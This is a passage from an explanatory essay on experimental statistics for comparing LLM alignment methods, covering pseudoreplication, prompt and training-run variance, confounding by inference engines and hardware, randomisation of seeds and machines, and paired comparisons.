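In *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993), Hurlbert lists simple, temporal and sacrificial forms of the error, all of which have counterparts in model training. Simple pseudoreplication is the case above, with one run per method and many answers. In the temporal form, researchers save five checkpoints during one run and count them as five runs. In the sacrificial form, they have replicates but waste them. For example, they might train three models per method, average the three scores on each prompt, and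 calculate the standard error from the scatter across prompts. This gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of the correct 3.2, and a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent.

More elaborate statistics don't automatically prevent this. Hagmann and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate fixed effects, such as the difference between two systems, together with the variances of random effects. Their basic significance test has a random effect for each test sentence but none for each trained model. For the six runs in the example, this test would give a standard error of about 1.8 points, because it treats a model's 400 scores as independent after accounting for the prompts. For a design like this one, Judd and colleagues' specification has a random effect for each run, one for each prompt's difficulty and one for how much the difference between the methods varies with the prompt. Estimating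 the last effect doesn't require repeated answers from the same run to the same prompt, because several runs of each method answer every prompt.

Schank and Koehnle object in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that Hurlbert's rule became one of the most influential doctrines in ecology and animal behaviour research with very little critical analysis. Hurlbert himself wrote twenty years after his review that some experiments without replicated treatments allow a valid test.

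One way to account for variation between training runs would be to borrow the variance from earlier experiments. If the standard deviation between runs in those experiments was three points, the scores of a single pair of models would have to differ by at least 10.4 points for the difference to be significant. But this calculation assumes that the new methods vary as much from run to run as the old ones did, which is doubtful given how differently DPO and GRPO behaved in the study by Liu and colleagues.

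### Treating the prompts as fixed

The opposite mistake is to repeat the runs properly but forget that the prompts are a sample too. Suppose a team carries out ten runs per method but writes only 20 prompts, and collects 20 answers to each prompt from every model. They calculate one average score per model and compare A's ten averages with B's ten. Their standard error of 2.2 points reflects the variation between runs but leaves out $\sigma_d^2/n$, the variance from picking prompts on which A does better or worse than usual. With only 20 prompts that term is large, and the correct standard error is 5.0 points. If the methods were equally safe over all prompts of this kind, the team would still report a difference 39 per cent of the time.

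Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Clark about experiments that draw conclusions about language from a handful of words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the usual tests can produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers still seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings.

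Machine learning experiments tend to have too few training runs, while psychology experiments tend to have too few stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on whether people can tell when someone is lying, in which the average study had 80 participants judging only 12 people. A typical comparison of alignment methods has hundreds of prompts and at most three runs. In the example, ignoring that the prompts are a sample lowers the standard error only from 3.2 points to 3.0, while ignoring that the runs are a sample lowers it to 2.0.

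### Can a benchmark be the whole population?

Some would say it is fine to treat the prompts as fixed, because a benchmark that everybody uses is itself the standard and there is no larger population of prompts to generalize to.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) collects 255,854 exam questions and reports one model's accuracy on the full set, 82.19 per cent, as the population score. Describing how that model does on those questions requires no sampling error, but the score still depends on how much each question counts. For other models, the paper uses a smaller sample that gives the exam subjects more equal weight. By the paper's calculation, this change of weights alone would lower the first model's score by about two points.

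The usual reply is that people want to know about questions the test doesn't contain. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, treats its 1,000 tasks as drawn from a larger hypothetical population. Wolsiefer explains that when psychological measures of implicit attitudes treat their stimuli as fixed, the results carry over to new participants only if the exact same stimuli are used. Treating prompts as fixed brings the same restriction, which is serious for a safety test. Users who want harmful help write their own requests, and a developer who trains on a public benchmark can correct those 400 answers without improving much else.

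Both sides would report the same difference between A and B. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) discusses an experiment on 96 lawyers and notes that the same estimate is unbiased both for those lawyers and for a larger group from which they might be a random sample, such as all lawyers in California. The sampling variances differ, so the dispute is about the width of the interval. I think the reply is right for most claims about safety, but few benchmarks are random samples of anything, and an interval based on random sampling does not account for the kinds of request that the benchmark's designers never thought of.

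Someone who treats the benchmark as the whole population of prompts still needs more runs, because fixing the prompts removes only the $\sigma_d^2/n$ term from the variance. With one run per method, the standard error in the example falls from 5.3 points to 5.2.

### The case that run effects are mostly an illusion

The argument so far holds only if $\sigma_u$ is large enough to matter. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that $\sigma_u$ is close to zero for ordinary image classifiers. If the same were true of alignment training, more prompts could replace more runs.

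Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. The average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, and some runs exceeded 95 per cent. To check whether high-scoring networks were better in general, he scored every network on each half of the test images separately. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

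He explains this by *independent errors*, meaning that whether a network gets one image wrong is almost unrelated to whether it gets another wrong. For one pair of test images, 36.2 per cent of networks classified the first correctly and 60.7 per cent classified the second correctly. If the two successes were independent, 21.97 per cent of networks should have classified both correctly, and 21.83 per cent did. Simulating all 10,000 test images as independent coin flips, each with its own probability, predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points between runs, close to the 0.149 he observed.

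Nearly all the spread in Jordan's test scores comes from the run-by-prompt interaction, $g$, which averages out over more images. He estimates that accuracy on unlimited new images would vary between networks with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. His results imply a $\sigma_g$ of about 0.145, almost the same as the example's 0.15. But they imply a $\sigma_u$ of about 0.0003, nearly a hundred times smaller than the example's 0.03. With a $\sigma_u$ that small, three runs and 4,000 prompts would give a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 2.5, and there would be little reason to train more models.

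### How to separate the two components

In Jordan's first method, which is easy to copy, researchers randomly split the prompts into two halves, score each run on both, and check whether runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. A run effect raises or lowers both scores together, while interaction and answer noise affect each half separately. The covariance of the two half-scores across runs of one alignment method therefore estimates $\sigma_u^2$. Paraphrases and prompts built on the same jailbreak template need to stay in the same half, or a run's chance success or failure on them will affect both scores and look like a run effect.

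His second method uses all the prompts at once. If scores on different prompts were independent across runs, the variance of a run's average would equal the sum of the variances on the single prompts divided by $n^2$. Any excess must come from scores that move together:

$$\hat\sigma_u^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\text{average score})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\text{score on prompt }p)\right]$$

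In the additive model with one answer per prompt, the first variance is $\sigma_u^2+(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$, and the subtracted part is $(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$. The difference is $\sigma_u^2(1-1/n)$, and multiplying by the factor in front, $n/(n-1)$, gives $\sigma_u^2$. So the method works for language models that sample their answers, and it doesn't require separating $g$ from $e$ first.

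Neither estimation method requires new testing if the researchers kept the score on every prompt, but both need a good number of runs. With the example's three runs per alignment method, the expected estimate is 0.0009 and its standard error is about 0.00096. The estimate could easily be negative, so a study of this size can hardly use its own data to show that three runs were enough. Twenty runs per alignment method would reduce the standard error to about 0.0003.

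Hagmann and colleagues also estimate variance components and combine them in a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that lies between test sentences. This coefficient is high when some sentences are much harder than others. But the difficulty of a prompt cancels out when methods A and B both face the same prompts, so high reliability doesn't show that a comparison between them is precise.

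### Does the argument carry over to alignment?

Jordan also found cases in which runs really differ, such as unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 points on the test set and an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited new sentences, which fits his argument. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its spread would remain on a longer test.

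The other exception is a test set that differs from the training data. Networks trained on ordinary photographs had an estimated run-to-run standard deviation of 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan does not know why. Short training also increased the variation between runs. After 4 passes through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 64, networks differed by 0.52 points even on an unlimited supply of new images.

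Alignment training is closer to these exceptions than to the main experiment. It is fine-tuning, often for only a few passes through the data, and jailbreak tests deliberately use requests unlike those in the safety data. A model may also become slightly more or less willing to refuse in general, which would move its scores on many prompts at once, whereas it is harder to see what would make an image classifier slightly worse at everything.

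The measurements support this, though they come from few runs. In the case where Fraser and colleagues reported the largest spread between seeds, subtracting the most variance that answer sampling could add left a standard deviation of about 0.033. Each score was 0 or 1, so if the prompts were independent, the subtracted variance also covers the interaction between run and prompt, and the remaining 0.033 would have to be a run effect shared across prompts.

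A stricter check uses the correlation of 0.984 that Chang and colleagues measured between models with different post-training seeds. At that correlation, departures on particular prompts make up only about 1.6 per cent of the variance in a model's profile. Rates between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so $\sigma_g$ can't be more than about √(0.016 × 0.25), or 0.063. Even if the study's 3,212 related prompts were worth only 100 independent ones, departures of that size would move a model's average by 0.6 points. Changing the post-training seed moved it by roughly two points, so most of that shift must be a real difference in how often the models comply.

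Jordan's argument is strongest for short tests. Models from different pretraining runs correlated at only 0.811, and the same calculation then allows a $\sigma_g$ of up to 0.22, enough to shift a score on 50 prompts by three points. The gaps that Zhang and colleagues saw on 24 questions mostly disappeared on several hundred. When two runs differ greatly on a few dozen prompts, it is better to add prompts before training anything else. With several hundred prompts or more, the evidence so far suggests that most of the remaining spread between runs is real. That evidence is thin, because one study had five runs per condition and the other had mostly two per base checkpoint, whereas Jordan had 60,000.

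## What should be randomised, and what does randomisation protect against?

In a clinical trial, each patient usually receives only one treatment, and doctors assign patients at random so that neither group starts out healthier. Researchers comparing alignment methods can mostly avoid unequal starting points by applying methods A and B to copies of the same base checkpoint, with the same training examples and seed, and testing both resulting models on the same prompts.

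Randomisation serves two purposes. *Random selection* determines which seeds, training examples and prompts enter a study, so that they represent all those that could have been chosen. *Random assignment* determines which machine, date and judging batch each run gets, so that no machine, date or batch is used mostly for one method.

The Greek-language experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) show why one seed cannot represent a method. The study fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same data and settings, using seeds 42, 43 and 44, and the average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. Someone who compared a harmless new recipe at seed 43 with the old recipe at seed 42 would have concluded that the new recipe did damage.

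More seeds would solve that problem, but they would not correct a faulty assignment. If all of A's models run on software that lowers scores, A's scores will be too low however many seeds are used.

### When a method lines up with a machine or a program

A comparison suffers from *confounding* when the groups differ in something besides the treatment, so that nobody can tell which difference caused the result. One easily overlooked confounder is the inference engine, the software that runs a finished model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference program, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. One model solved 78.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with the engine Ollama. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the same model's vulnerability differed by 8.9 points between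 engines, about three times the standard deviation between runs in the example.

The largest gaps came from default settings. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt and penalised repeated words, and switching off the penalty raised the model's maths score by 11.7 points. After Pape and colleagues aligned such settings, rounding differences still moved some scores by a few points. Researchers cannot correct for the engine by subtracting a constant, because its effect depends on the model. Another model's maths score, for example, stayed within 0.4 points on all the engines. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, even within one engine, changing only the routine that computes attention altered the text of the answers to 39 to 55 per cent of prompts.

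Comparing a new method with a score copied from another paper risks this kind of confounding. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, and found that only 36 per cent named the engine. They advise rerunning the older method on the same engine as the new one.

Hardware may matter too. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on five computing clusters, and its accuracy on a 30-question maths test varied by up to 8 points. Some of that variation is probably sampling noise, because repeated evaluations of one model on this test had a standard deviation of at least 5 points. With that much noise, even averages of ten evaluations would typically span almost 4 points across five identical clusters.

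When researchers can't keep the hardware constant, they can still keep it from favouring one method. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (*Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a diffusion language model, which can revise words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Standard training teaches the model to fill in blanks, and their corrective training also teaches it to recognise wrong words. They tested both versions on repairing faulty programs.

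Zhang and colleagues first trained a model with each method using seed 42 on four graphics processors, then repeated both runs with two more seeds on two processors. To check whether the number of processors mattered, they compared seed 42 with the average of the other seeds. The share of repaired programs differed by at most 0.15 points for either method, whereas the methods differed from each other by 4 to 5 points. With only one four-processor run per method, this check could have missed an effect of about a point, but not one large enough to explain the result.

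In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that also trained the model on correct words. After two or more rounds of revision, its repair rate was 1.6 to 2.1 points lower than its competitor's. They had trained the two on different types of processor, with different versions of a software library, and had run each only once. They report all this openly, but no analysis can now separate the effect of the training from that of the machine or chance.

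The test programs also differed between the methods by accident. The test generator was written in Python, which reorders certain collections each time it starts, so the same seed inserted different errors for different models. This added noise but no obvious confounding, since the reordering was unrelated to the method. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 6,204 of 9,087 pairs in which the programs were identical, the advantage of corrective training after one round of revision fell from 2.9 points to 2.7.

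### Assigning seeds, data, machines and judges

Suppose the researchers in the example have two machines and enough compute for eight runs, and they want to vary the training data as well as the seed.

They begin by writing down the seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving every random step in training a new seed in each run, and using the same seeds for A and B within a pair of runs. (How much that kind of matching helps is a separate question.)

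Next they draw four subsets from the pool of safety examples and train both methods on each. If the subsets overlap heavily, the runs will vary less than they would with fresh data, but without any overlap each subset holds only a quarter of the pool, and a method may behave differently with so little data. Bouthillier and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws examples at random and puts each one back before drawing the next. This keeps the subsets large but repeats some examples.

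The simplest way to prevent confounding by machine is to use only one. If that would take too long, the researchers can balance the machines:

| Day | Data subset | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | B |
| 2 | 2 | B | A |
| 3 | 3 | A | B |
| 4 | 4 | B | A |

The experimenter randomly chooses which subset goes with which day, and on which two of the four days A gets machine 1. This random choice also justifies a permutation test. Let $h$ be the number of points by which machine 1 raises a model's harmful-compliance rate compared with machine 2. Apart from noise, the difference between A and B is $\Delta+h$ on days 1 and 3, when A uses machine 1, and $\Delta-h$ on days 2 and 4, when B uses it. If A is five points safer and $h$ is two points, the four differences are −3, −7, −3 and −7. Their average is −5, which is correct, and half the gap between −3 and −7 is the effect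 of the machine. If A had always used machine 1, all four differences would have been −3, and the error would not have been detectable from the data.

| Effect | Can the plan separate it? |
|---|---|
| Method | Yes. Each method has one run on every day and subset and two on each machine |
| Machine | Yes. Each machine trains two models with A and two with B |
| Data subset and day | Only together, because subset 1 always goes with day 1 |
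| A machine that suits one method better than the other | No. It would look like a difference between subsets 1 and 3 and subsets 2 and 4 |
| A subset that suits one method better than the other | No. With one run per method on each subset, it would look like luck |

With only eight results, the researchers have two degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information) left for estimating the noise after they estimate the average, the effects of the method and the machine, and the three differences between subsets. The plan is therefore better at removing bias than at measuring uncertainty.

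Assigning runs to machines at random would be worse. If we randomly assigned four runs to each machine, three or four runs of one method would end up on the same machine 49 per cent of the time. A three-to-one split leaves half of $h$ in the difference between the methods. It is better to balance known nuisance factors and use randomisation for unknown ones, such as which other jobs were slowing the machine down.

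Sometimes a nuisance factor can't be separated from the method. If A needs so much memory that it only runs on machine 2, the researchers can't balance the methods across machines. They can still train a few extra models with B on both machines to see whether the machine affects B's results, though this won't show how A would have done on machine 1.

The eight models give 3,200 answers to the 400 prompts. The researchers should remove all labels, put the eight answers to each prompt in the same batch and send the batches to the judge in random order. Then, if the provider updates the judge halfway through, the change affects both methods equally. Pape and colleagues warn that hosted models can change without the user's knowledge, so results from them hold only for the time of the test. The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) acknowledges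 that some of the variation it attributes to the systems under test may come from its judge. The researchers can measure the judge's variation by having it mark some answers twice.

Human raters need the same protection. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors labelled answers independently, without knowing which model had written each answer or how the automatic judge had marked it, and settled their disagreements before unblinding. Mixing methods within a batch does not remove a judge's bias against the style of one method's answers.

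### Why seeds 0 to 4 are good enough

Researchers rarely draw their seeds at random. They use 0 to 4, or familiar numbers like the 42, 1234 and 2025 in Zhang's study. This works as well as a random draw if they choose the seeds before seeing any results. A seed only sets the starting point of a random number generator, and a good generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated sequences, so nobody can tell in advance whether seed 3 will give a safer model than seed 71,204.

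The choice of seeds becomes less sound once the results influence it. In the Greek experiments, the run with seed 43 left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the other two. A researcher could easily have called that run broken and dropped it, which would have raised the average from 73.8 to 76.3. Rules for excluding failed runs therefore have to be fixed in advance too, and be the same for both methods.

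Researchers should also avoid reusing the seeds on which they tuned a method, because the chosen settings may suit those seeds better than most others. New seeds can also help check an existing result. Zhang and colleagues added two more seeds after they had the results for seed 42. After one round of revision, corrective training was 5.0 points ahead on the new seeds alone, the same lead as on all three seeds together.

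### Why varying more can make an average more accurate

Bouthillier and colleagues showed in 2021 that holding as much as possible constant in an experiment can backfire when researchers are judging a training method. Their models were small by today's standards, and their five tasks were classifying photographs, dividing images into objects, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting how protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system.

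For each source of randomness, they trained a model 200 times while changing only that source. The sources included the data sample, the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They did another 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise. They studied hyperparameter tuning separately, repeating each of three search methods 20 times with up to 200 trials per search.

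Resampling the data caused the most variation. The starting weights, data order and hyperparameter searches each caused about the same amount of variance, generally less than half as much as resampling the data. The differences between successive published records on these tasks were about as large as the total variation.

However, each resampling changed the test set along with the training set. Bouthillier and colleagues found that they could predict most of the variation by treating every test item as an independent coin toss. Much of the largest source of variation they measured therefore comes from which items happened to be in the test set, and both methods share that variation when they are tested on the same prompts. The result doesn't show that the choice of training examples matters more than the starting weights.

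Their argument for varying everything rests on a formula. Suppose each of $k$ runs of a method has variance $V$, and the scores of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of a sum contains the variance of every term and the covariance of every pair, so the sum of the scores has a variance of $kV+k(k-1)\rho V$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

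If the runs are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. But if all the runs share something that could have turned out differently, such as one data subset, it shifts their results in the same direction, and the variance never falls below $\rho V$.

In the example, one run has a standard deviation of three points. Suppose half of this variance came from the data subset, so that runs on the same subset had a correlation of 0.5. The average of three runs on three different subsets would have a standard error of 1.7 points. With three runs on one subset, the standard error would be 2.4, and even with a hundred runs on that subset it would be 2.1. The three runs on one subset would agree more closely, so a researcher who estimated the standard error from their scatter alone would get 1.2 and think the experiment had improved.

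The most thorough procedure repeats the hyperparameter search for every run, which took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours for a hundred runs. Searching once and then varying everything else over a hundred runs took 21 hours, 51 times less. These runs gave as accurate a result as a hundred thorough runs on some tasks, but only as accurate as two on others. Varying only the starting weights, the usual practice at the time, was at best as accurate as two thorough runs and took just as long as varying everything except the search.

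Bouthillier and colleagues started all their BERT runs from one pretrained model, so they did not measure variation between base checkpoints. Later work on language models supports the formula for this source of variation. The variance shares that Chang and colleagues measured imply a correlation of about 0.63 between models that share a data recipe and a base checkpoint. The standard error of a recipe's average vulnerability fell from 3.44 points with one model to 1.99 with three models from different base checkpoints. By the formula, three models from one base checkpoint would have reduced it only to about 3.0.

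It is less clear how much the alignment data and hyperparameter tuning contribute, because none of the language-model experiments described so far resampled the data or repeated the tuning for each run.

### The probability that A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues also proposed a rule for deciding whether one method is better. Researchers pair each run of A with a run of B and count the share of pairs in which A does better. This share estimates $P(A>B)$, the probability that a new run of A would beat a new run of B. If the methods are equally good, this probability is 0.5. Resampling the pairs many times gives a confidence interval for it. The rule declares A better if the whole interval lies above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. The data must therefore show that A wins more often than not, but only that it could win three times out of four. In the example, counting only the variation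 between runs, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a true difference of about 2.9 points.

They tested the rule on simulated results, with variances taken from their five tasks:

| Decision rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run per method, fixed threshold | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs per method, same threshold | Under 5% | About 90% |
| $P(A>B)$ from 50 runs per method | About 5% | About 30% |

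Comparing averages does badly here because the threshold is fixed at a typical published improvement, about two standard deviations of a single run. A gap that large means that A beats B about 92 per cent of the time, so comparing averages misses most improvements where A wins between 75 and 92 per cent of the time. A t-test would avoid this problem because, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out, it adjusts the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation is good evidence against single runs and fixed thresholds, but not against comparing averages.

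The rule also needs more runs than most alignment studies have. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 runs per method are enough to keep the chance of missing a true 0.75 probability that A beats B to 5 per cent. With only three runs per method, A wins all three pairs one time in eight even if the methods are equally good. Every resample of three wins is also three wins, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 1 and the rule leads to the false conclusion that A is better.

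### Reproducibility without a single fixed seed

Researchers can vary the seeds and still let others reproduce their results, as long as they publish the seeds they used. To make sure their runs were repeatable, Bouthillier and colleagues tested each source of randomness with five seeds, executed each of these five times, and checked that training gave the same result after an interruption. They also kept the graphics processor, driver and training software versions constant within each task, because changing these changed the results. They then gave each run its own seed.

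Even so, one of their five tasks never became exactly repeatable, and neither did Chang's pretraining run, so publishing the seeds does not replace publishing the weights.

Fixing a seed is still useful for finding bugs. It is also the only way to isolate one source of randomness, and Bouthillier and colleagues used it to measure each source in their 200 reruns.

### Unequal tuning

Suppose the team behind method A tries twenty learning rates for A but runs method B with the default from an old paper. Every run of A benefits from the tuning, so using more seeds doesn't remove A's advantage. Random assignment is hard to apply here because researchers know which method is theirs.

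The diffusion study shows how large such an effect can be. One checkpoint with corrective training had a program repair rate 7.8 points higher than the variant that also trained on correct words. Both stopped after 2,000 training steps, but they followed different learning-rate schedules. The better model's learning rate had risen to only about a tenth of its intended peak by the end, while the variant's had peaked after two steps and then fallen almost to zero. When Zhang and colleagues compared two models that had both followed the variant's schedule, the gap was 1.6 points, so most of the apparent effect of the training method had come from the schedule.

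Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-evaluated published methods for training language models to solve maths problems. When they tested the methods under the same conditions, reinforcement learning improved the models far less than the original papers had claimed. The original evaluations had used different programs and temperatures, and temperature alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 15 points.

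Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature for each model. This is fair only if researchers choose the temperature on separate questions, since picking the best of eleven temperatures on a 30-question test mostly rewards luck. In the example, both methods should likewise get the same number of tuning trials, scored on prompts outside the 400.

A method with more settings needs more trials to find good ones, so giving both methods the same number of trials does not guarantee that they are equally well tuned. Using identical settings can also favour one of them, since a learning rate that suits A may not suit B. If each method is tuned with only one search, the result also depends partly on chance.

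Another option is to show that the conclusion holds over a range of settings. The diffusion models revise any word whose probability falls below a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues tried three thresholds. At every threshold, models given corrective training repaired at least 17.8 per cent of the programs, while those given standard training repaired at most 15.6 per cent. This rules out the threshold as the explanation, but not the learning-rate schedule. Changing the schedule changed the results of corrective training by 5 to 7 points after two or more rounds of revision. Both methods used the same schedule in the main comparison, and it may have suited one better than the other.

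## When does it help to give both methods the same seeds and prompts?

Researchers comparing methods A and B nearly always give both the same prompts, and many also give both the same seeds. Either choice is a form of *pairing*: each score for A has a partner for B from matched conditions, and the researchers analyse the differences within pairs. An identity that holds for any two random quantities determines how much precision this adds:

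$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to be high together and low together. If both have variance $V$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the right-hand side equals $2V(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance of the difference, a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative one increases it. (Miller works through a case with a correlation of 0.5 and gives the saving as a third, but his own formula takes the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, which is a half.)

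### Shared prompts

Two models' scores on the same prompts usually correlate, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much this helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. He separates two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Their variances add up to the *total noise*:

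$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A-B]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A-B]\big)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big(\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A-B]\big)}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\epsilon$ is the sampling seed. In the example, with one checkpoint from A and one from B, the data part is $\sigma_d^2+2\sigma_g^2=0.085$ and the prediction part is $2\sigma_e^2=0.32$.

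Wang illustrates the gains from pairing with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, so without pairing the scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
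|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing requires no extra runs here, since both models have already answered the same problems. The unpaired 95 per cent intervals in Meta's report on Llama 3 are around ±7 points, so without pairing, two models would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

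Pairing and averaging work well together. Pairing cancels the difficulty that a question has for both models, while averaging $K$ answers to each question divides the prediction part by $K$ and does not change the data part. Averaging therefore helps more when the prediction part is the larger of the two, and Wang found that it usually is after pairing. On the maths test MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two models being trained from the same starting checkpoint and tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth.

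In the example, comparing two checkpoints on 400 prompts with one answer per prompt gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Four answers reduce it to 2.0 and twenty to 1.6, while unlimited answers would reduce it only to 1.5.

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, but a rough calculation suggests that the finding also holds for jailbreaks. Suppose the 20-answer averages that Chang and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.945. A single answer would then have a reliability of 0.46, so 54 per cent of the variance in single answers would be prediction noise. For two models from different pretraining runs, whose profiles correlated at 0.811, the paired prediction variance would be about six times the data variance. For two models from the same base checkpoint, it would be about seventy times the data variance. These pairs differed only in their seeds, and two different alignment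 methods would probably agree less.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging several answers per question. On CRUXEval, another programming test, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise was about the same. Miller gives a simple example of this shift. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each of those chances becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging more answers per question can't remove this added variance, though it could have removed the original prediction noise.

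Average compliance also doesn't show how compliance is distributed across requests, which matters for safety. Wang describes a model that solves every problem one time in ten and another that always solves half of the problems and never the rest. The second has the better average, but if someone can check the answers and keep trying, the first eventually solves everything. Likewise, if a model complies one time in ten on every harmful request, an attacker who tries each request 20 times will succeed at least once on 88 per cent of them. If a model always complies with a tenth of the requests and always refuses the others, its average is the same, but the attacker will succeed on only that tenth, however many times they try.

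### Why averaging answers does not remove training noise

Wang's calculations assume that randomness affects each question separately. This is true of sampling seeds, since a lucky answer to one question does not make the next answer luckier. Wang points out that the assumption fails for training seeds, because a single training run affects all of a model's answers. The run effect $u$ in the example represents this shared influence.

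Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. On a general-knowledge test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fewer did. He concludes that variation between seeds is not the statistical standard for deciding whether two models differ. That is right for comparing two checkpoints, but a comparison of two methods must also account for variation between runs.

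In the example with one run per method, unlimited answers reduce the standard error for comparing the two checkpoints from 3.2 points to 1.5, but for comparing the two methods only from 5.3 to 4.5, because that error also includes training variation. In the Greek fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, training variation was roughly twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually quote. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang paired the questions and averaged over five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the difference between two training curves from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But each curve came from a single run, so those standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

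### Common random numbers

The same identity applies to runs. If run 1 of A and run 1 of B tend to score above or below their averages together, some of that random variation cancels in their difference. Simulation researchers have long tried to achieve this with *common random numbers*, which expose two versions of a system to the same random events. For example, they would compare two ways of staffing a call centre by simulating both with the same customers calling at the same times. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) explains that each pair of simulations gets a new seed, so the differences are independent of one another.

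*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applies the idea to learning systems. If the two methods' scores have equal variance and correlate at $\rho$ across seeds, $r$ paired runs estimate the difference between them as precisely as $r/(1-\rho)$ independent runs. At a correlation of 0.9, ten paired runs are as precise as a hundred independent ones.

Sharma tested the use of shared seeds in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes for 100 households. He trained the government with and without the option of paying everyone a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Across three training objectives and two outcomes, the correlations between runs with the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under the objective that rewarded both output and equality, the basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1. Pairing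 the runs by seed gave a 95 per cent interval for this change of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating them as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one. Adding a basic income then changes the details but not the regime. It is unclear whether alignment training has anything comparable.

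Researchers can also use the same source of randomness to sample different models' answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) presents a method for doing this. On benchmark tests, the method needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same conclusions.

In head-to-head comparisons of answers, however, coupling changed the win rates themselves. The way researchers pair runs can change the share of pairs that A wins, even though it doesn't change the average difference. In the example, a true difference of 2.9 points gives A a 75 per cent chance of beating B when the runs are independent. If seed-matched runs had the same average difference but correlated at 0.8, A would win 93 per cent of the pairs. Researchers who publish a probability that A beats B should therefore state what the runs in each pair shared.

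### What two runs can share

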